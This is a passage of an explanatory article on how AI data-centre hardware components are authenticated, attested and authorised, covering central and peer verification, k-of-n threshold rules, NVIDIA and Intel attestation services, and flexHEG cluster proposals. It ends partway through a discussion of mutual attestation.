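# Central and peer-to-peer verification of component authorisation in AI systems, with k-of-n threshold rules

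## What does it mean to authorise a component?

Component authorisation means deciding, for each part of a computer system, whether it may operate. A component is any part with its own identity: a chip, a chiplet (one of several small dies that make up a single processor), a switch, a server or a software agent. In an AI system, groups of chips called accelerators do most of a model's arithmetic, switches carry data between them, and ordinary processors start the jobs. Software agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks, may run on this hardware.

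People want these checks for different reasons. Before a hospital sends patient records to rented machines, it wants to know that nobody has altered the machines' chips. A government that restricts exports of AI chips may want a smuggled chip to stop working. Either could use central or peer verification. Under central verification, one controller or service checks every component and decides for the whole system. Under peer verification, the components check one another without a single controller making the decision. Both arrangements can use a threshold rule, which lets the system go ahead once it has at least k out of n approvals.

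Some servers on the market have eight accelerators and four switches, twelve components in all. The chip maker NVIDIA sells accelerators called GPUs and switches called NVSwitches. Its Hopper generation has a confidential computing mode, which shields data from the rest of the machine and covers exactly eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* reproduces the output of a check on one of these servers.

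### A genuine chip without permission

Suppose a thief takes the server to another country and switches it on. Accelerator 5 holds a secret key from its manufacturer, so it can still pass authentication by proving which chip it is and that it is genuine. It can also pass attestation by producing signed evidence that it runs the manufacturer's unmodified firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. But it lacks authorisation, which is a decision under a stated policy that it may operate. No measurement of the chip will reveal this, because the theft did not change the firmware.

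*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a reference architecture for checks of this kind from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It makes the same point with laptops. A company may want only the healthy laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. A policy based on make and firmware cannot tell the two groups apart, so it also needs something specific to the device, such as a list of the company's own keys.

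NVIDIA's commercial products also keep this distinction. NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, which covers authentication and attestation but not authorisation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists thirty-one entries that a check reports for each GPU in version 3.0 of the format, and none concerns permission to operate. Passing the check is also not enough for a GPU in confidential mode to start work. NVIDIA requires the user or the management software to switch it explicitly to a "ready" state, and Google Cloud instructs its customers to do so again after every reboot.

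Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposes a much stricter separation, in a design that nobody has deployed. A chip would first complete secure boot, a start-up procedure that accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature. It would then search its memory for a licence, a signed permission that names the chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. Without a valid, unused licence, it would send an error message and do no computation. The stolen accelerator 5 would pass secure boot but then only send the error message, unless the thief had also taken unused licences for it, in which case it would run until they were used up.

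### One check from start to finish

Birkholz and colleagues name three roles in a check. The attester, here accelerator 5, produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide whether the attester may do something. A relying party might be a service that holds the decryption key to an AI model and releases the key only to devices in a good state.

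The verifier first generates a nonce, a value it will use only once, and sends it to the accelerator. Without the nonce, someone could record the evidence from a healthy chip, alter the firmware, and replay the recording. In NVIDIA's example, the tool generates one 256-bit nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches.

Accelerator 5 then measures itself. A measurement is usually a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of code, which changes if the code is altered. A protected part of the chip collects the hashes, adds the nonce and signs the bundle. This part must be isolated from the firmware it measures, since altered firmware could otherwise forge a report that shows no changes.

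Only the private key, which stays on the chip, can produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if a single bit of the message has changed. The verifier also needs to know that the public key belongs to a real accelerator and not to a program imitating one, so the manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the key to a device it made. Checking the manufacturer's signature requires another public key, which may have its own certificate, and the chain must end with a key that the verifier trusts without a further certificate.

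Verification stops at a root of trust, which is whatever the check relies on without checking it further. On the verifier's side, this is usually a preinstalled certificate. On the chip, it is the secret key and the circuitry around it. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes how AMD fuses such a secret into its processors. If an attacker controls the root of trust on either side, the evidence can pass every check and still prove nothing.

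The manufacturer can also revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance because a key has leaked, so the verifier checks the certificate's current status. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* defines a signed response that gives the status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown". NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to stop using a GPU and get a replacement if the GPU's own certificate chain contains a revoked certificate.

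After establishing that accelerator 5 recently produced the evidence, the verifier compares the evidence's measurements with reference values, which are the measurements it expects from an acceptable component. NVIDIA publishes reference values for its GPU, switch and network-card firmware through a public service documented on an IETF wiki page. A policy can accept any value from a set of approved versions or within a range, rather than requiring an exact match with a single value.

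Hardware attestation schemes differ in detail, but *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) describes a generic protocol with three steps: challenge, attest and verify. The protocol ends when the verifier outputs true or false. Authorisation also needs a decision and an enforcement point.

NVIDIA's *Architecture* sets out the whole sequence for the twelve-component server in sixteen steps. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is in the right mode. It appraises the GPUs and, if they pass, the switches. It tests the results against a written policy, which NVIDIA supplies and the customer cannot change. Then it checks the topology, or whether the devices are connected to each other as expected, because twelve sound components wired incorrectly could pass twelve individual checks. It sets the GPUs to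 ready only after this check.

The ready state is the enforcement point here, the place where a refusal takes effect. Designs differ in how tightly they tie enforcement to the decision. The multi-GPU tool combines the decision and its enforcement. On a single GPU, the command that NVIDIA documents for setting the ready state takes no attestation result as input, so the link depends on the operator running the check first and respecting its outcome. A key-release service makes the link tighter because it can withhold the key, but it protects only what the key unlocks, so a refused chip could still run another model.

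Even a perfect check can only establish the chip's past state. A matching nonce proves that the chip signed its evidence after the verifier sent the nonce, but the measurements in that evidence may date from start-up, hours earlier. The chip's state can also change a moment after signing. Birkholz and colleagues hold that a policy can narrow this race condition but never remove it.

### Failing closed and failing open

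Sometimes the check cannot finish because the verifier or the network is down. A system fails closed if it then refuses operation, and fails open if it lets operation continue. Birkholz and colleagues make failing closed the default, so the relying party treats an attester as non-compliant until an authentic result arrives that satisfies the relying party's policy.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) applies failing closed at the level of circuits. It proposes thousands of small "security blocks" inside each accelerator, each controlling a minor but necessary operation such as addition or data routing. A block's usage allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the allowance, every operation lowers it, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls. Petrie's reason is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place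 with no internet connection, so the chip has to stop when it receives no "on" signal.

NVIDIA's software licensing for virtual machines fails open at first and closed later. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that starts without a licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes, after which its computing performance drops to an idle level. A licensed machine that loses contact with the licence server also gets a grace period before its performance drops in the same way.

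Failing closed can cause false refusal, the rejection of a component that should have been accepted. A lawful owner whose link to the authoriser breaks could lose the use of all eight accelerators. Petrie proposes licences that last for days and, in an emergency, delivering licences by satellite link or on a physical storage device. He also points out that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. Failing open has the opposite weakness, since anyone can escape the check by unplugging the cable. Twenty free minutes do a software vendor little harm, but they would be a serious weakness where the check guards the key to a secret model, because someone could copy the key in that time.

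### What "k of n" can count

Saying that two out of three have approved is incomplete without saying what the two are. They could be at least three different kinds of thing, and their approval means something different about the server in each case.

A component threshold is the minimum number of parts that must hold authorisation. The owner might let the server run if at least ten of its twelve components hold authorisation, so that one or two failed accelerators would not stop the rest. NVIDIA's tool requires all twelve to pass. The right threshold depends on how often parts fail and whether they tend to fail together.

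A verifier threshold sets how many verifiers must approve a component. For example, accelerator 5 might be accepted if at least two of three verifiers approve its evidence. Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, reviewed 40 research protocols for checking whole groups of devices and found that some rely on neighbours, a jury of other devices or a consensus procedure to judge the evidence. An IETF draft by Zhang, Labiod and colleagues (2024), *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture*, proposes combining results from several verifiers because a single one may behave inconsistently. Using several verifiers does not necessarily create a threshold, though. Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, describe verifiers that coordinate to assess one complex attester.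 If each verifier appraises a different part of the machine, such as the processor or the accelerators, two approvals out of three would leave one part unapproved.

A signer threshold is the minimum number of key holders who must sign. In Petrie's licensing proposal, a licence for accelerator 5 could require signatures from a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two thirds. A thief with only one regulator's key could not then forge a licence. Cryptographers can also split a single signing key so that no holder ever has all of it.

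None of these rules can replace another. Every regulator might sign a licence for accelerator 5 without checking its firmware, and three verifiers might agree that a chip's firmware is perfect even though the chip belongs to someone else.

### Who decides, who enforces and who issues permission

"Central" and "peer" describe separate choices within a system. Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to hold several roles and several entities to share one role. Ahmadi and colleagues found a protocol, SIMPLE+, in which each device validates its own measurements and the central verifier only collects the results. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) is about mutual attestation, in which every node is both attester and verifier. One of its examples is a system of AI agents and tools from providers that do not trust one another. The table compares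 four designs by who decides, where a refusal takes effect and who issues permission.

| Design | Status | Who decides | Where refusal takes effect | Who issues permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of an eight-GPU server (NVIDIA) | Commercial | One verifier, local or remote, under NVIDIA's policy | The ready state of the GPUs | The operator, through the tool |
| Offline licensing (Petrie) | Proposal | A regulator, left unnamed | Firmware on each chip | One regulator or several jointly |
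| Embedded off-switch (Petrie) | Proposal | An authoriser, left open | Thousands of circuits on each chip | One key-holder or a quorum |
| Mutual attestation (Imamura) | Prototype | Each node, about its peers | Each node, by withholding its data | No separate issuer |

The embedded off-switch is the clearest mixture of central and distributed control. One authority could decide for every chip in the world, while each chip would enforce the decision in thousands of places. Mutual attestation distributes both decision and enforcement, but every node still depends on the makers of the secure hardware for its root of trust.

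In Petrie's licensing proposal, one of these choices can undo another. He argues that chip manufacturers should probably not decide on licences, because they have a conflict of interest, though they could distribute approved licences from their existing servers. But each chip checks a regulator's signature using a public key in its firmware, and it accepts that firmware because the manufacturer has signed it. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could therefore write firmware that skips the licence check, however many regulators have to sign each licence.

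## How does a central controller check every component?

A central controller starts from a list of the components it expects. It challenges each one, collects the signed evidence, compares the evidence with reference values and combines the results into one answer. If the answer is good, the controller or its operator releases a key or lets the workload start.

NVIDIA has offered a check of this kind commercially since July 2023. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, its cloud service at first handled only the H100, the Hopper GPU in the example server. In August 2024, NVIDIA opened early access to a version that checks several GPUs and switches together. A stable version followed in October 2024, and support for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, in January 2025.

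### Which components belong on the list

The controller's list of components to check should include every part that could read or change the data unnoticed. The switches don't need to be on the list in NVIDIA's ordinary confidential computing mode, because each GPU encrypts its data before sending it over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and the receiving GPU decrypts it. A compromised switch would receive only encrypted data.

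The encryption slows some workloads, so NVIDIA offers a second mode called Protected PCIe, which the example server uses. According to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, this mode treats NVLink as trusted and sends data across it as plain text. A switch with altered firmware could then copy a hospital's records as they passed through, so the four switches need checking as well as the eight GPUs.

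Protected PCIe mode also requires all eight GPUs in the server to belong to one confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor shields from whoever runs the physical server. In ordinary confidential mode, each GPU can belong to a different confidential virtual machine.

The twelve components do not include the processor. Intel (2026) notes that a GPU cannot provide complete confidential computing alone, because the virtual machine on the processor moves data to and from the GPU and sets up the encrypted channel between them. Intel's commercial attestation service, Trust Authority, therefore offers a composite check. It appraises the evidence from an Intel processor itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and puts both sets of findings into one signed token. Both the processor and the GPU must pass, because each verifier appraises only one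 of them.

### From evidence to claims

The server controls the GPU through a driver, which collects the signed report and the certificate chain for the signing key. NVIDIA's tool can also load evidence from a file, so another machine can appraise it. Evidence loaded this way is only as fresh as its nonce.

The verifier turns the evidence into claims, most of which have the value true or false. NVIDIA lists three certificate chains for each GPU: one for the GPU's own key, one for the driver's signed file of reference values, and one for the start-up firmware's. For each chain, the verifier records whether the chain has expired, whether NVIDIA has revoked it, and whether the response to the revocation check contains a matching nonce.

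The verifier then checks that it could fetch both reference files, that their signatures are valid, that their versions match the GPU's, and that the two files do not both supply a value for the same measurement. The comparison of measurements means little without these checks, and its result is one of the thirty-one claims. Two more claims show whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging facilities are off. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* follows the same pattern, with twenty-three entries for each switch and one reference file instead of two.

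Whether a component passes also depends on policy, which can change while the hardware stays the same. Before December 2024, NVIDIA's service passed GPUs with certain pre-release drivers even though the certificates for the drivers' reference files were on hold, a form of revocation. Since then, customers have had to opt in for GPUs with such drivers to pass.

### One bad GPU in a batch

For a group of GPUs, NVIDIA's service returns one overall result and a separate set of claims for each device. The overall token includes a hash of each device's claims, so if anyone alters the claims afterwards, they will no longer match the hash.

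Intel documents a check of two GPUs in which the first passes everything. The second has a valid certificate, the right nonce and a valid signature, and it reports the same driver and firmware versions as the first. But its measurements fail the comparison, and neither version matches its reference file. One failed GPU is enough to make the overall result for the batch false.

The relying party can still decide otherwise. Intel suggests using each device's claims to judge whether that GPU is within acceptable limits or should be quarantined. A relying party could therefore set a threshold of seven passes out of eight and send work only to the GPUs that pass. Intel's sample policies, however, all require the overall result to be true, and most add a condition that every GPU must meet, so for a batch of eight they amount to an eight-of-eight rule.

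NVIDIA's tool for the twelve-component server has a fixed policy, so the operator has no such choice. Each stage of its sequence depends on the one before, so if one GPU fails, the operator also doesn't learn the condition of the switches or the topology. NVIDIA does not explicitly say that the GPUs stay unready after a failure, so an operator who relies on this should test it with a device that is set up to fail.

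### Who acts on the result

Intel's sample composite token records a good result for the GPUs but gives the processor an "OutOfDate" security status and lists six security advisories with it. The relying party has to read the token and decide whether to accept the outdated processor firmware. It has to act quickly because the sample token expires five minutes after issue.

The customer sets the GPUs to ready on the server itself, which requires root privileges (full administrator rights) according to NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* for the multi-GPU tool. This suits the hospital because it checks rented machines for its own protection and gains nothing by cheating.

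A central controller's check does little to restrain a customer under suspicion. A thief with administrator rights could skip the check and issue the ready command by hand. A key-release service could still stop the thief if someone else ran the service and required a fresh token.

### The remote service and the local verifier

NVIDIA's customers can send the evidence to NVIDIA's cloud for appraisal or appraise it on their own servers. *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* covers the cloud service. The "Most Secure" label is NVIDIA's own judgement, and the document does not support it with a comparison of the attacks each option would withstand.

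The remote service runs in an attested enclave, a protected environment that can itself be checked, and signs its results so that a third party can verify them. A local verifier runs on the customer's side, where an attacker who controls the software around it might fake its answer. The drawback of the remote service is that the customer must disclose more. NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, and deletes them once it no longer needs them, according to the privacy notice in its *Introduction* to the service.

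NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a verifier that compares measurements with reference values locally, but still uses NVIDIA's cloud services to get those values and check for revocation.

| Task | With the remote service | With the local verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the evidence | Customer's server | Customer's server |
| Comparing it with reference values | NVIDIA's cloud | Customer's server |
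| Supplying the reference values | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Reporting revoked certificates | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Certifying the device's key | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |

Only the second row changes. Trust Authority also has a local option, but Intel claims only that it reduces real-time dependence on NVIDIA's service. With Intel's default arrangement, the customer gets no composite token during an NVIDIA outage. The local option avoids requesting a verdict from NVIDIA, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference files and certificate revocation status. A customer could perhaps store the reference files, which stay valid for a given firmware version. Storing the revocation responses would defeat their purpose, because the nonce is meant to rule out old ones.

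A customer could also write a verifier from scratch. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking products, provides for custom verifiers. NVIDIA would still certify the devices and publish the reference values that the verifier checks them against. An independent verifier can catch a mistake in NVIDIA's appraisal software, but not a false reference value or a certificate that NVIDIA should never have issued.

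### Missing, extra and misplaced devices

A server can return twelve valid reports without containing the right twelve devices. In a relay attack, someone could replace accelerator 5 with an imitation. When the challenge arrives, the imitation forwards the nonce to a genuine GPU in another building and returns that GPU's signed reply. The certificate, nonce and measurements are all correct, but the data will go to the imitation. In the abstract of a conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed open challenges that include binding separate components into one trusted system to prevent relay and substitution.

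A controller can help detect wrong or substituted reports by comparing the connections that devices list. NVIDIA's claims for a GPU can include identifiers for its links to switches, and the claims for a switch can include the switch's own identifier and those of its links to GPUs. If accelerator 5 lists switch 2 but switch 2 does not list accelerator 5, then one report is wrong or comes from a different machine. In a server where every GPU connects to every switch, eight GPUs and four switches make 32 connections, and each should appear in the reports from both devices. NVIDIA marks these entries as optional, so a controller that depends on them must require them.

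The controller also needs to check the number of GPUs. A missing GPU might be a hardware fault, or someone may have hidden it from the controller to use it for unauthorised work. An extra GPU is dangerous in Protected PCIe mode because it could receive unencrypted data from the switches. Intel's sample policies check every GPU in the token but not how many there should be, so a machine that should have eight GPUs would pass with seven sound ones. The expected number has to come from outside the machine being checked, because compromised software there could leave a device out of both the count and the evidence.

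Even if the number and arrangement of GPUs are correct, some may not be the owner's hardware. NVIDIA builds the same policy into the tool for every customer, so the policy cannot list one customer's GPUs. If a thief swapped accelerator 5 for another genuine GPU of the same model, wired in the same way, the tool would probably accept the replacement. The claims include a unique identity for each device, so an owner could catch the swap by comparing those identities with its inventory.

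### From one server to a rack

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of hardware that works as a single machine. According to VentureBeat, it has 72 GPUs and 36 processors, or 108 components before counting switches. A requirement that every component pass is much harder to meet at this size. If each component independently had a 99.9% chance of passing, all twelve components of the smaller server would pass about 98.8% of the time, but all 108 would pass only about 89.8%.

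The rack is on the market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports revenue of $20 billion, or nearly that, from the platform's first quarter of production shipments, which ended on October 25, 2026. These sales do not show that anyone is attesting the rack as a unit.

NVIDIA's documentation covers attestation for several of the platform's parts, including the NVLink 6 switch chip and the ConnectX-9 network adapter. Attestation can also cover individual components within a system. For switch systems, NVIDIA lists separate evidence for the management controller's software, a reprogrammable chip, the processor's start-up firmware and the NVSwitch firmware. Evidence also comes from a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that records what the processor loads as it starts.

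The TPM keeps its record in special registers. For each new measurement, it replaces a register's value with a hash of the old value combined with the measurement, so software that loads later cannot erase an earlier entry. According to NVIDIA, when a verifier queries the switch tray, the TPM returns a quote, which is a signed statement of the register values. A controller that treated this tray as one component would rely on something else to combine all these results correctly.

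The evidence for attestation of the whole rack comes mainly from announcements. In January 2026, NVIDIA presented Vera Rubin as its first platform with a rack-wide trusted execution environment (a hardware-protected area for code and data). Its Vera processor supports confidential computing, unlike its predecessor, Grace. This closes a gap but also concentrates trust in NVIDIA, which makes both the processors and the GPUs in the new rack. In the Hopper server, Intel or AMD makes the processor and vouches for it.

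NVIDIA (2026) repeated the promise in a May press release, saying that hardware-level attestation would ensure the system was "tamper-proof". Attestation can reveal altered firmware, but it cannot stop anyone from altering it. The release does not describe the order of the checks, how their results combine or whether one bad GPU would disqualify the other 71. It names eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing but does not link any of them to this rack. According to the small print, NVIDIA offers many features on a "when-and-if-available" basis.

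A few weeks later, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson mentioned an NVIDIA solution for confidential computing across several nodes, but still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. They also reported inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. VentureBeat was enthusiastic about the rack, provided that the attestation claims hold up in production. It also cited an industry survey in which 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation.

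Intel's interface accepts at most eight GPUs per request, and Intel does not list Rubin GPUs among those it supports. If it supported them under the same limit, checking a rack of 72 would take nine requests and return nine overall results. Another controller would have to confirm that the nine batches covered 72 different GPUs in the same rack, and then apply a rule to the nine results.

Google Cloud may offer NVIDIA's rack-scale confidential computing on hardware older than Vera Rubin. In October 2026, the Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* that Google would be among the first to provide the service, and gave GB300 NVL72 machines as an example. Those machines use Grace processors, for which NVIDIA lists no confidential computing support, so the protection presumably differs from what NVIDIA promises for Vera Rubin.

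### One security chiplet for a whole package

The same arrangement can fit inside a single processor package, where the components are chiplets and one of them acts as the controller. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* describes a design in which a main security chiplet has a full root of trust and each of the others has a smaller one. The article recommends two Rambus product lines for these roles, so it is a vendor's case for the design, and it reports no tests or deployments.

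Each small root of trust protects its chiplet's identity key, helps to enforce secure boot and produces evidence. The main chiplet checks the identities against a package-wide policy, which includes lists of approved and forbidden parts and any revocations. It then confirms that the required chiplets have started in approved configurations and that nobody has rolled them back to older firmware. The package may enter privileged states only after these checks pass. Because the policy names the chiplets that must pass, the rule need not be a count of how many have passed.

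The design uses one authority because chiplets may come from several manufacturers, and if each applied its own rules about debugging, updates and acceptable partners, an attacker could look for gaps between those rules. But if only the main chiplet were protected, an attacker could take over a poorly protected input/output chiplet and use the package's internal links to reach the rest. The design therefore gives every chiplet enough security hardware to prove its identity and encrypt its messages, and only the main chiplet decides whether to accept that identity.

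One chiplet might derive its identity key from tiny physical variations in its silicon, another might generate one from random numbers, and a third might receive one from its manufacturer. A verifier outside the package need not account for these differences, because the main chiplet can supply evidence for the whole assembly. The package then becomes one entry on the server's longer list. If the main chiplet is compromised, that entry can look sound whatever the other chiplets are running.

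## How do two components check each other?

In mutual attestation, two components, such as accelerators 5 and 6, each check the other as the central controller did. Each therefore needs a root of trust and reference values for its peer, and a way to refuse, usually by withholding its data.

### Two checks over one connection

Imamura built a small working example with two Python programs, A and B. Each program generates a nonce and a temporary key pair, then sends the other its nonce and public key. Each then combines its own private key with the other's public key to get a shared secret, which someone who sees only the exchanged messages cannot work out. This method is called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. From the secret, the programs derive one key for encrypting messages and another for the check.

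B then records a hash of its own source code in a TPM. The TPM signs that record together with a second hash, which covers A's nonce, both temporary public keys and the checking key. A verifies the signature, recomputes the second hash from its own copies of the four values, and compares B's source code hash with the reference value. B checks A the same way, and they exchange encrypted messages only after both checks succeed.

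The example shows the order of the steps but offers little security. Each program simulates a TPM in software and accepts any signing key its peer sends. Each program also measures itself, whereas in a real system Imamura would have a protected part of the machine do this.

### Binding the proof to the connection

The second hash prevents relay attacks. Suppose an impostor takes B's place and relays evidence from a healthy machine, C. The evidence covers the keys of the connection between C and the impostor, which differ from the keys A is using, so A rejects it. The impostor could pass A's public key to C, but then only A and C would know the secret, and the impostor could not read the data.

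Many encrypted connections use TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, notes that TLS can establish a peer's network identity but gives no assurance about its hardware and software. A draft standard by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, adds that assurance once a TLS connection is open. Both ends can derive a value from the connection's secrets that nobody outside the connection can compute. The attester hashes this value together with its public key and puts the result into its signed evidence:

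binding value = Hash(public key ‖ exported value)

The ‖ sign means one value follows the other. The receiver computes the same hash from its own end of the connection and rejects the evidence if the two hashes differ. The binding value also serves as a nonce, because every connection has new secrets. Either end can be the attester, so two exchanges make the attestation mutual.

The draft forbids either end from sending application data before attestation finishes. It also bans session resumption, a shortcut for reopening an earlier connection, because a resumed connection could carry data before the check. The attester must generate its private key inside the protected environment and keep it there, since anyone with a copy could impersonate the attester. Attestation evidence goes out of date, so a long connection needs repeated checks.

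The timing of the check matters. Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, analysed seven ways of binding evidence while TLS is still setting up the connection, and found that all of them could let a client accept evidence from a different machine. Checking after setup avoids this flaw, but in July 2026 its formal analysis was still in progress. The standard is also at an early stage. According to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, the responsible working group had adopted only Mihalcea's document on use cases by September 2026.

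### Forming a cluster of peers

A large training job needs many such connections, and they carry too much data for slow public-key encryption. One proposal for setting them up comes from work on AI treaties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a design that would let states or companies prove claims about how they use AI chips without revealing their technical secrets. For instance, a company could prove that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation.

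Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it, check it against rules or block it. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the device's secret keys. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could have the power to set the rules. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and early versions might have to compromise on security.

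Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out how these devices would form an encrypted cluster:

1. Someone declares which devices may send data to which, giving each device a unique ID.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It gets their public keys, either (a) by asking an external governance system for permission and keys, or (b) by looking the keys up in a local table.
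4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved receiver and sends it to them.
6. Each receiver decrypts the session keys from its senders and can also check that it has approval to communicate with them.
7. It loads the approved session keys into the circuits that decrypt its incoming data.

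Suppose the plan has accelerator 5 send data to accelerators 6 and 7. Accelerator 5 encrypts its session key twice, once for each receiver. It then encrypts its data with AES-GCM, a fast method that uses a key shared by sender and receiver and lets the receiver detect any change to a message. Switches can pass the encrypted data along without a key. Switches that also do calculations on the data, such as adding up results from several accelerators, would need to be flexHEG devices too.

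The description of step 5 doesn't include a signature from the sender. Anyone can encrypt a message with accelerator 6's public key, so an impostor could send accelerator 6 a session key in accelerator 5's name. A working version would need to prevent this, for example by having each sender sign its message.

The seven steps also don't include an exchange of measurements. A device needs the right private key to decrypt the session keys, and having that key is some evidence that nobody has opened its enclosure. But a device with outdated, vulnerable firmware would also have its private key. Petrie and colleagues suggest a separate safeguard, in which the guarantee processor blocks the chip unless it installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. The devices could also attest to one another before step 4.

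### Asking for approval or using a local table

The choice in step 3 determines how much of the cluster's formation depends on a central party.

| | (a) External governance system | (b) Local table |
|---|---|---|
| Where the public keys come from | The system sends them with its approval | A table supplied in advance |
| Who approves the connections | The governance system, which can set time or bandwidth limits | Nobody outside the cluster |
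| Who learns the cluster's configuration | The governance system, before work starts | Only the devices, unless they report it |
| Public-key work in a very large cluster | Less | More |
| If the outside link fails | No new cluster can form | New clusters can still form |

With option (a), the devices still exchange keys directly, but a central party authorises every connection. That party can therefore see how many chips a developer is using and how they are connected. Petrie and Aarne think this transparency could be useful for international agreements, though a company that considers its cluster design a trade secret might object to sharing it.

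Petrie and Aarne also expect central approval to reduce the amount of public-key cryptography, which could become significant if every device in a very large cluster communicates directly with every other. With 10,000 devices, each would encrypt its session key 9,999 times, for a total of about 100 million encryptions. But step 5 is the same under both options, and they don't explain where the saving would come from. The governance system could reduce the work by handing out the session keys itself, but then it could also decrypt the traffic.

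Option (b) depends on whoever writes the table, although it looks more independent. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be the chip manufacturer, and note that NVIDIA already supports something similar for attestation on machines without an internet connection. Whoever writes the table could add a key that belongs to no real chip, and every device would treat the key's holder as a peer. For international use, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the chips' manufacture publish its own table. Comparing the tables would expose a false entry in one of them, but not one that all the parties had copied from the same source. A local table also goes out of date, so if someone steals a device's private key, the other devices will keep accepting it until they get a new table.

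### One session key per sender

AI workloads often send the same data to many devices, so the protocol gives each sender one session key for all its receivers. Twelve devices therefore need twelve session keys. With a separate key for each pair, they would need 66, and each sender would have to encrypt the same data separately for each receiver.

The drawback is that a receiver can impersonate the sender. Accelerators 6 and 7 both need accelerator 5's session key to read its data. With AES-GCM, anyone who has the key to decrypt and check a message can also create a valid one. An attacker who compromises accelerator 7 can therefore send accelerator 6 false data that appears to come from accelerator 5. They can also read anything accelerator 5 sends to accelerator 6 alone, if they can intercept it.

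Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key, which accelerator 7 does not have, to sign a hash of its earlier messages. Accelerator 6 could then detect that some messages were false, although it might already have used them in its calculations. More frequent signatures would shorten the delay but require more public-key computation. The signatures would not stop accelerator 7 from reading messages.

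### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the NVLink traffic of an H100, the GPU in the example server, would take about 3% of its computing power. They assume that the GPU transfers 900 billion bytes per second over NVLink and can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers. They put the encryption at roughly 50 operations per byte and add half as much again to detect changes, for a total of 75:

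(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.034

The same method gives about 11% for traffic between the GPU and its main memory, and 0.5% for traffic over PCIe, the slower connection to the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne present these as order-of-magnitude estimates. The 8-bit figure is the H100's peak rate for matrix multiplication. Encryption is a different kind of calculation, so ordinary GPU code would probably need a larger share, though dedicated circuits could need less.

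The estimate was hypothetical for the H100, whose NVLink connections have no encryption of their own. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA introduced NVLink encryption with the Blackwell generation. Asad and Grunseid (2026) have since measured Blackwell hardware in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, comparing the same server with confidential computing on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

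Encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by about 10 to 18%, and small messages took about four times as long to arrive. The GPUs' own calculations hardly slowed down. The slowdown of a whole job therefore depended on how much time the GPUs spent communicating, so a share of the GPU's computing power is a poor way to estimate it. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower. Running a trained model was 1 to 3% slower with well-configured software, but 30 to 40% slower with some standard configurations.

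### Knowing what a peer should look like

Mutual attestation requires A to have a reference value for B, and B to have one for A. Suppose a programmer writes B's hash into A's code. This changes A's code and therefore A's hash. The programmer then writes A's new hash into B's code, which changes B's hash, so the value in A is wrong again. Each correction creates another error. In symbols, the programmer needs two hashes, a and b, such that:

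a = Hash(A's code, including b)

b = Hash(B's code, including a)

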